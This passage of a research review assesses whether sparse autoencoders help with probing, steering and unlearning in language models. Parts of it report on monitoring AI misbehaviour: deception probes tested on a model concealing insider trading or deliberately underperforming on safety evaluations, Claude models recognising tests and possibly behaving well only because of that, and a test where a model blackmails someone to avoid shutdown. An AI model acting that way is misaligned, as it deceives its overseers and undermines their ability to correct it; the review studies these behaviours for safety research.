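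The team also trained a classifier on only the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE leaves out, and it did about as well as the classifiers that used latents. Bricken and colleagues didn't investigate this, but suggested that shrinkage, which makes latents too weak, might leave a little of every concept in the error. A good score from a set of latents is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the right concept, since the error can produce a good score too.

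### A test on 113 datasets

Anthropic had studied a single problem, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to subtle ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The team mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

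The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. The five baselines used raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees, and a small neural network. All of the methods took their input from the last token at layer 20, where the baselines performed best.

Picking the best of many methods by their test scores can easily mislead you. Suppose ten classifiers are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance moves each test score by about 0.02. The best of the ten will score about 0.83 on average, although it's no better than the others. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method on separate validation data and looked only at that method's test score. They did this once with the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added, then checked whether the second choice did better. They called this the "quiver of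 arrows" because it measures how much a practitioner gains from adding a method to the ones they already have.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected this because an SAE loses some information, and then tried four conditions in which fitting thousands of weights should be harder.

| Condition | What the team varied | What it compared |
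|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | The best method with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples with the property | The best method with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Different test data | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered text | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

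The last two rows compare the methods directly because validation data that is mislabeled, or unlike the test data, wouldn't show which method to choose. SAE probes gave no advantage on average in any of the four conditions. On the altered test data, they often did worse than logistic regression.

In one of the SAE's failures, a latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. The latent's automatic label was about mentions of living rooms, yet it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Of the eight latents the probe used, the one that did best in French had a label about laboratory equipment.

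Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether accidental cues were the main problem. For three tasks, they asked a language model to rank the probe's eight latents by how relevant their labels were, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised OOD scores by only 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, much less than the scores had dropped when the data changed. In the living-room case, the latent that looked most relevant was the one that stopped working, so anyone choosing latents by their labels would have kept it.

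Sparse autoencoders came closest to the hoped-for advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About 25% of its labels were wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text was much more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate on the whole dataset with corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels were right.

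### Gains that disappeared

Subhash and Josh, the study's two first authors, also wrote about it on the forum in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They describe their findings as much more negative than those they had posted a few months before. Promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline, which they found discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

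SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets only because the pair had picked the best method by its test score. When they used validation scores instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would win. Nanda also suggested running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores. To the pair's surprise, this exposed accidental cues in a dataset, which they had thought only SAEs could do, although it took more effort than using SAEs.

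The third disappointment for Kantamneni and colleagues was max-pooling, which had helped at Anthropic. It raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the max-pooled SAE probes could use the whole prompt, while the baselines read only the last token. Anthropic had max-pooled the raw activations as well, but this is a poor baseline because a single number in an activation usually means little by itself, so its maximum means little too.

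A fairer rival is an attention probe, which learns where in the prompt to look. If $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$, its score is

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

The learned weights $q$ determine how much each token counts, and the weights $v$ determine how strongly its activation indicates the property. When the team added this probe to the baselines and chose between the last token and the whole prompt for each side, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. All these shares come from small counts. The paper says the experiment used 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

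Newer SAE designs didn't change the result much. The team compared eight designs, from the original 2023 version to Matryoshka SAEs, on a smaller Gemma model. Later designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

A commenter objected to using the same layer for every task, because the concept a task needs might be clear at a different layer. The commenter argued that baselines could make up for this by combining many weak signals, which a probe with a few latents could not do. The person who replied accepted that this could favour the baselines somewhat but predicted that it wouldn't make a big difference, though nobody in the thread tested this.

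### Google DeepMind looks for harmful intent

Google DeepMind's team ran a similar project in parallel and published it in March 2025. The team chose one task, detecting whether a user wants to do harm, because it had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might give SAEs an edge. A request still counted as harmful if the user had bypassed the safeguards and the model no longer refused.

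The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests were disguised, and some of the harmless ones contained alarming text. The requests in the OOD set came from other sources and used kinds of disguise that hadn't appeared in training. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the probes read layer 20, where they worked most reliably.

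The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and just over 0.999 on the OOD set. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. The team then tried probes with 2 to 50 latents, choosing them either by the difference in averages or by a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. The two methods gave similar results. Five latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. These probes were nearly perfect on validation data too, but they did worse than the linear probe on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

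The SAEs may have performed worse because they missed concepts that matter mostly in conversations. Google DeepMind had originally trained them on the chat model's activations, but used ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages, with no replies from the model. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also trained the old ones further on it. Both improved the SAE probes by about the same amount, but the further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data.

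The team also compared linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions with linear probes trained on the original activations, which helps locate the problem.

| SAE | AUROC lost, training set | AUROC lost, test set of the same kind | AUROC lost, OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These probes could use everything in the reconstruction, so the limit of $k$ latents doesn't explain their losses. The reconstruction was almost as good as the original on data like the training data, but the loss from using it was 16 to 27 times as large on OOD data, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly there. The linear probe on the original activations wrongly ranked fewer than one in a thousand pairs of OOD examples, compared with about one in twenty for the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions.

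Smith and colleagues hadn't expected the linear probe to do so well on such a complicated task, and they saw many practical uses for monitoring that takes so little compute. However, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the low false positive rate an alarm needs. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, includes a linear probe for falsified information with an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of cases when allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when allowed them on 1%.

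### Why did the SAE probes transfer worse?

Both kinds of probe classified new in-distribution data almost perfectly, so Smith and colleagues ruled out simple overfitting to the training examples. The SAE probe must have relied more than the linear probe on signals that failed on out-of-distribution data. The team suggested four possible reasons for this and guessed that several applied.

The first explanation was that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, so even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The category might also be fuzzy and depend on the labelers' opinions, though it would then be odd that a linear probe transfers so well. The second was that harmful intent is simple but the SAE has learned the relevant concepts badly. The third was that the SAE hasn't learned some of them at all, so the probe has to approximate them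 with other latents. The last was that an SAE may represent accidental cues just as clearly as the concepts that matter, so training a probe wouldn't favor the right latents.

The experiments already described support the last three explanations. Extra training on chat data helped, which suggests that the original SAEs had missed or muddled some concepts. Probes on the reconstructions showed that information was lost even without a limit on the number of latents. The living-room latent was a badly learned concept, while Anthropic's formatting latent clearly represented an accidental cue. The first explanation is harder to test because nobody has a perfect SAE. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a perfect SAE should do better on OOD data. Marks, whose method for removing a gender bias Casper had rated highly, thought it might well not.

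The comparison was also a little unfair to SAEs. The question-mark example at the start of this section comes from this study. The team noticed that a latent that seemed to detect question marks was among the best at separating its two datasets, because only the harmless one contained questions. It removed this and other formatting differences before the final experiments. Without the SAE, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same cues and transferred less well. Smith and colleagues therefore said their results understate how useful SAEs were, although they thought they could plausibly have found the cues some other way.

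They called the result disheartening, but it was only one of several reasons they decided to do less work on SAEs. They also noted that their result was consistent with a recent test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, to detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B. It then tested them on situations unlike the training data, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that logistic regression on raw activations was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text. The SAE probes' disadvantage was less clear on the harder task of telling deceptive responses from honest ones, which is closer to what a lie detector is for,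 because the methods performed fairly similarly.

### Where SAE probes won

Two companies reported better results for SAEs in 2025. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI tested probes on GPT-4o, using an SAE with 512,000 latents. The probes were meant to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes beat probes on raw activations.

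Their preferred method was to ask the model whether the text contained violence, for example, and then train a linear probe, without an SAE, on the activations that followed the question. This takes extra computation for every text, so they recommended SAE probes only where that is impractical. Their ordinary probes on raw activations used the last token or max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues had found these baselines too weak, so comparing against an attention probe might have reduced the SAE probes' advantage.

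Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a comparison that did include attention probes. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents. To protect its customers, it could train the classifier only on synthetic messages, but the classifier had to work on real ones. Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, and its SAE probes kept more of their accuracy on real messages than ordinary probes or attention probes did. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probes.

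This is the best support so far for the idea that SAE probes transfer better. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the result, but it also reported that a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of them was enough. The SAE probes also had no advantage over ordinary probes on English-only data.

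Goodfire suggested several reasons why its results differed from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. The task was to classify each token instead of a whole prompt, and many messages were in Japanese, which Llama handles less well. The SAE was fairly small, with 32,768 latents, and Goodfire expected a larger one to split concepts more finely and transfer less well.

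The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that the positive and negative results needn't contradict each other. The studies differ in which activations they read, how they combine tokens, which latents they keep, and which classifier and baseline they use. The survey warns against attributing the whole disagreement to max-pooling.

The successes also don't quite match the original idea that a classifier using only a handful of readable latents couldn't rely on accidental cues. Tillman and Mossing got their best results with about 1,000 latents. Goodfire fed the SAE's activations into a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved with more latents, and with SAEs that had more latents active at once. In these studies, SAEs seem to have worked best when they supplied many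 inputs, but a person can't check a classifier with that many inputs by reading a few labels.

### Tests from 2026

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, returned to lie detection using Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 latents. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four quite different types of lie. The logistic regression probes had the following AUROCs.

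| Type of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong multiple-choice answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

SAEs again gave no advantage, but here the linear probe failed as well. Scores were clearly above chance only on the first type of lie. On the last type, both probes tended to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. The team also asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, then trained and tested probes on the same type of lie. These probes scored between 0.61 and 0.92, so most of the difficulty seems to come from training on one type of lie and testing on another. Linear probes don't always transfer, even though Google DeepMind's was near-perfect. The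 small differences between the columns mean little, because Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests.

On real models, a defender can always suggest that the property being classified isn't one of the model's own features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. It measures F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier catches most cases and raises few false alarms. The best SAE, a Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Because every property tested is a real feature, Smith and colleagues' first explanation can't account for the gap. The probes did have an advantage, since SAEs are trained without labels.

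*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) accepts that SAEs do badly on OOD data but rejects the conclusion that linear probes are the answer. Its toy example has three overlapping features, two of which are present at a time. The training data pair the first feature with the second and the second with the third, while the OOD data pair the first with the third. SAEs couldn't reconstruct the new combination, even when the researchers trained them on the correct answers, and linear probes can fail on new combinations too. Sparse coding, which searches for the best dictionary entries separately for each input, recovered all three features. This resembles Google DeepMind's earlier observation that an SAE's encoder is a rather weak way of looking things up in its dictionary. If the encoder is also the main problem in language models, a slower search might rescue some of what SAEs have learned, but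 a toy example with three features is too simple to show whether it is.

There is better evidence from neurons than from SAE features that a classifier with fewer inputs learns fewer accidental patterns from its training data. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model needs an external tool, such as a search engine, to answer a prompt. A linear probe with 94,720 inputs had an AUROC of 0.9998 on its 900 training prompts but only 0.880 on new ones. A probe with 151 inputs based on individual neurons reached 0.934 on the same new prompts. This shows less overfitting, but not better transfer to out-of-distribution data, because the new prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. The test also covers only one benchmark.

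## Do sparse autoencoders help to change a model's behaviour?

Steering a model means changing its activations, while classifying a text only requires reading them. Casper wanted researchers to start from a fixed list of changes to a model's behaviour and compare SAEs with other ways of making them. Several teams have since run roughly this kind of test.

### Two ways to steer

You can steer with a latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation on each token. For the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, Anthropic used a variant called clamping. You run the SAE, set latent $i$ to a chosen strength $\alpha$ whatever it was before, and decode. You then add the reconstruction error back, so that the model doesn't lose whatever the SAE missed. Everything except latent $i$ cancels out, and the new activation is

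$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\, d_i$$

In section 1's example, the activation was (1.3, 1.6, 0.9), and latent 4 had a strength of 2.0 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Clamping this latent to 0 changes the activation to (0.1, 0, 0.9). Clamping it to 10 gives (6.1, 8.0, 0.9).

The main rival, difference in means, doesn't need an SAE. You collect some texts that contain a concept and some that don't, average the model's activations on each set, and subtract:

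$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

You then steer by adding a multiple of $w$. This requires contrasting examples, and $w$ captures every difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. A latent might be a cleaner direction if the SAE has learned the right one.

Conmy and Nanda's first results, which Google DeepMind's team posted in April 2024, were mixed. Earlier researchers had made GPT-2 XL write angry text by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm". Steering with a single latent for anger gave a better trade-off between angry text and damage to the model's predictions. Conmy and Nanda had less success with a vector that made the model talk about weddings, which got much worse when they kept only the latents that were easy to interpret. Some latents that were active on the contrasting prompt mattered a lot, and they weren't sure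 why. But they improved the original vector by removing directions for some spaces that had been added only to make the two prompts equally long.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the labels of latents in Google DeepMind's public SAEs. The methods that learn from examples got up to 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

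A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, gives two examples. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

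Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, because steering too weakly leaves out the concept and steering too strongly ruins the answer. They chose the strength that worked best on five instructions and scored it on another five.

| Method | How it changes the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns edits to the activations | 0.741 |
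| LoRA | Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | Learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the latent with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the examples | Adds the direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 |
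| Linear probe | Adds the probe's weights as a direction | 0.098 |

SAEs steered badly, but so did most other methods that add a direction to the model's activations. Difference in means beat SAEs in only about 60% of direct comparisons. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting these concepts but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well can still steer poorly. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAEs' score stayed at about 0.17.

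In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, latents mostly outperformed directions that Anthropic computed from a handful of examples. AxBench suggests that this advantage disappears when the simple method gets more data. Every concept in AxBench came from a latent's label, which should have helped SAEs. But the labels, which language models had written, often described single words and missed more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the SAE has to steer toward a concept its latent doesn't represent, while the other methods learn that concept from examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

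### The partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, kept AxBench's scoring but chose and labelled the latents differently. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

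On several forums, the chosen latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The pair also tested 100 random latents with their old public labels and got low scores similar to AxBench's. When they kept the old labels but used the latents their method had chosen, steering improved. So bad labels weren't the only problem, and many of the latents in AxBench were probably poor for steering.

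They also tuned the strength separately for each latent, and say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. But the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength separately for each concept. So their tuning seems to have differed from AxBench's less than the reply suggests, and the main difference seems to be that they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and the pair didn't run LoRA on the new ones. Prompting did better with the new labels than with the old ones, so the new concepts may just be easier, and LoRA might have improved too. The two papers also test different things. AxBench tests whether a method can produce a concept someone else chose, while the reply shows that an SAE has some latents that steer well. If you need one particular change, it may not be among the 50 best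 matches.

Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't get good results from steering Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs, and they don't recommend the method for commercial products. They call it "an exercise in *controlled* damage" to the model. They find steering more useful for checking latents' labels, since if turning up a latent makes the model write about baseball, the latent probably does have something to do with baseball.

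### Do readable latents steer better?

The filter for latents with little effect came from *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). The paper distinguishes the text that activates a latent from the text the latent makes the model write. Labels for latents tend to mix up the two. The paper's output score measures whether turning up a latent produces the words its direction should promote. Latents with high output scores steered the model much better than latents that only matched their input well, even when the latter looked relevant to the concept.

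Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more readable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability by the latents' explanation scores, and steering by the AxBench score. The SAEs' rankings on the two measures had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, but slightly negative among those with an L0 above 500.

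The team then chose latents by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence about its next token. Steering scores were 52.5% higher on average than when latents were chosen by output score, but their correlation with readability fell to about zero. Researchers who make SAEs more readable therefore can't assume they are also making them better for control, though this doesn't mean that clear latents are bad for steering.

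Anthropic ran into the same problem in May 2026 with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what a model's layers compute instead of rebuilding one activation. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two of its units that were both active on the word "green" and promoted words for green. When Claude had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first unit changed its answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second unit fed mainly into units for colour codes on web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about green's code.

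To test whether these connections help in general, the team made ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit could change the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank that unit first. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| What Opus saw about each unit | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
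| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it most, plus the later units it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual information was barely better than guessing, but the team had picked these groups because that information couldn't tell the units apart. In a group of five, even the best score would put the right unit at about 2.4 on average, a modest improvement on the 3 expected from guessing. The same method helped with a test in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Several units seemed to be about desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail the person when the team turned it up. It was also the only one connected to units for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to units for discussing it. Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and they didn't test ordinary SAE latents.

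Splitting may be another reason the obvious latent steers badly, since the latent with the best score might cover only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and suggests including them. But you need labelled examples to train the probe, just as Jørgensen and Hansen needed tags. With labelled examples, you can also compute a difference in means, so any SAE method that uses them should have to beat that. Neither output scores nor Wang and colleagues' measure needs labelled examples.

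### Removing knowledge

Developers may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help people make biological weapons. Researchers call this unlearning. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried it on two small Gemma models, using biology questions from a dataset that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They could make a model fail some of the questions by clamping a single biology latent, with very little effect on its performance in other subjects.

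Clamping the latents to zero didn't work, so the team had to use negative values. In the example from section 1, clamping latent 4 to −10 moves the activation to (−5.9, −8.0, 0.9). No latent has a negative strength on real text, so this goes beyond deleting a concept and pushes the activation in the opposite direction, possibly to a point the model never produces by itself. Zero may not be enough because the information is also in other latents and in the reconstruction error. One of Anthropic's classifiers worked using the reconstruction error alone.

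When Farrell and colleagues clamped several latents at once, they removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that clamping can work if it is conditional, meaning that it changes the model only on some inputs.

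### A narrow success

Conditional steering also produced the best early result for SAEs. The software company Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to find bugs. Tests that used regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, raised more false alarms, but the model kept writing them. Benchify had asked a second model to rewrite the tests. It had also tried changing the prompt to stop the regular expressions, but the first model then began to ignore other instructions.

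In late 2024, Karvonen and colleagues steered the model away from regular expressions, intervening only when a latent for them was active. Wu and colleagues cite this as an exception to SAEs' mixed record, because no method in the comparison removed more regular expressions without doing more harm to the code. The baselines included directions from probes the team had trained on its own labelled data. One researcher on the forum wrote that, if the result was true, it was the first application of SAEs to a problem found in the wild.

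Critics have called the setting contrived, and the forum discussion gives some reasons to agree. Ordinary software can find a regular expression in a piece of code, so you could throw away any test that contains one and ask for another. If the model breaks the rule 10% of the time, this takes 1.11 attempts on average. The average becomes high only with many such rules, reaching 8.2 attempts with 20 of them. Karvonen called this method a strong baseline that the team hadn't considered and suspected that it would do well. Conmy suggested checking the output every 100 tokens or so, going back when a regular expression appeared, and inserting a comment telling the model not to use one.

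The researcher who had praised the result also thought good labelled data would be annoying but not fundamentally difficult to collect here. He put the chance that the team had just been unlucky with its probe data at about 30%, and guessed that larger models would follow long instructions well enough to make the problem disappear. Benchify had not put the method into production at the time. Karvonen said the team was now looking for tasks where software can't check the result with a text search, because steering was most likely to be practical there.

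### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had this kind of problem in September 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and often said that it was in one, so it might have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers therefore steered the model against this awareness. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that they used both SAE latents related to evaluations and differences between contrasting prompts, such as one describing a scenario as real and another describing it as fiction. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Even with the steering, it was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5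 knows when it’s being tested*, so the increase doesn't show that it was secretly hostile.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers this a good example of useful work, but also a disappointment for SAEs, which did no better than simple steering vectors. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from late 2025, Nanda says that what worked was subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. He leaves out that, by Hua's account, the researchers had also noticed SAE latents related to evaluations becoming active more often as training went on. But once you know that you want to suppress awareness of tests, it's hard to justify training an SAE that works no better than a pair of prompts.

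Steering was less informative for Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers again steered with latents and contrasting prompts, and the model mentioned tests less, but its rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed. Hua guesses, without much confidence, that a change in training had made the model rely less on noticing a test as a reminder to behave well. A commenter raised the possibility that steering might make a model less willing to talk about being tested without making it any less aware. If so, a low rate of misbehaviour under steering would not be very reassuring, whether the direction came from an SAE or from contrasting prompts. More realistic tests would reduce the need for steering, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes developing them as "a central, but solvable, problem".

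## Why did Google DeepMind's team step back?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". On 19 April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) had listed scaling SAEs up and doing basic science on them as the team's two main goals.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing improvements to SAEs but kept them as a tool. They did not commit to abandoning SAEs, and they denied that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. But they no longer hoped that a little extra work would let SAEs make any model easy to understand. They thought SAEs were unlikely to be a game changer soon and plausibly never would be, and they said the same of transcoders and crosscoders (SAEs that cover several layers at once). They also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested"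 in SAEs, since so much investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability.

The team still saw value in some SAE research. It wanted less competition over sparsity and reconstruction, and more work on why SAEs fail at practical tasks and whether anyone can fix that. It was also interested in SAEs that take much less compute to train, since a slightly worse SAE is acceptable if you no longer expect to find a model's true features. The team could imagine returning to SAEs if somebody made real progress on the core problems, and it admitted that it's extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

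### Why did a few defeats matter so much?

It's hard to know how well an SAE works because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from finding such a list, and they weren't sure one exists. But many goals might not require one. A decent approximation could be enough to tell whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

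To test whether SAEs were getting closer to being that useful, the team looked for a downstream task, one you can describe without mentioning interpretability. It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Even an SAE that only came close to a good baseline would have been worth improving if it worked in a clearly different way.

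On the team's own task, detecting harmful intent, SAE probes did clearly worse than a linear probe on out-of-distribution data. The team didn't think this alone was enough to change direction, but it also cited negative results on classification by Kantamneni and colleagues, on steering in AxBench, and on unlearning by Farrell and colleagues. Most of the successes with proper baselines seemed niche or contrived to the team, although it saw "signs of life" elsewhere, such as unlearning in diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. In an exchange with Marks, Nanda also pointed to the defects that researchers kept finding in SAEs, such as absorption and missing features. He thought that if SAEs were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

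This is a reasonable way to combine weak evidence. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose SAEs are equally likely to be a big advance or a modest tool. A big advance would beat the baseline on 60% of well-chosen tasks, and a modest tool on 20%. A failure to beat the baseline is then twice as likely for a modest tool (80%) as for a big advance (40%), so one failure halves the odds of a big advance. The odds after four failures depend on how independent the failures are.

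| How you count the four defeats | Odds of a big advance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four are independent evidence | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| The two classification studies tell you nothing | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| All four have the same cause | 1 to 2 | 33% |

By the time Google DeepMind's team published its results, it was less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on its task. If a perfect SAE might lose, losing is weak evidence against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues' study relied on a similar expectation, so this doubt affects both classification results.

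All four studies also relied mainly on Google's Gemma models, so a weakness in the SAEs for those models could have contributed to their poor results. Smith and colleagues describe the other studies as parallel external work, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote one of them and Conmy co-wrote another. People who work together may share ideas about which tasks are worth trying, though this overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

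The argument also depends on how hard people had looked for applications. For most of 2024, researchers had spent much more effort on improving SAEs than on using them, so good uses might have been scarce partly because few people had searched. But the argument is supported by the team's choice of a task where it expected SAEs to have an advantage, since SAEs still did much worse.

Nanda put a lot of weight on the size of the gap between the SAE probe and the linear probe. He would have been happy with an SAE probe that did slightly worse, but he took a big difference to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, whether or not the SAE was at fault. If harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, an SAE could describe the model correctly and still be a poor tool for catching harmful requests. So the evidence supports the team's practical decision to spend less time on SAEs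 better than it supports any diagnosis of what is wrong with them. Marks thought some of the evidence should count against interpretability in general.

The people involved drew different lessons. Nanda said his team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result. One commenter, apparently a colleague of his, now saw SAEs as similar to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that aren't necessarily the true ones. This commenter thought SAEs could still suggest hypotheses, but wasn't sure they did so better than methods that need fewer resources to set up or use only a model's text. Another commenter, who had worked on the early experiments, had become more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole and had mostly moved to other work. Nanda thought most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery. He leaned towards making that the field's central focus,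 but wasn't sure.

### New projects and more SAEs

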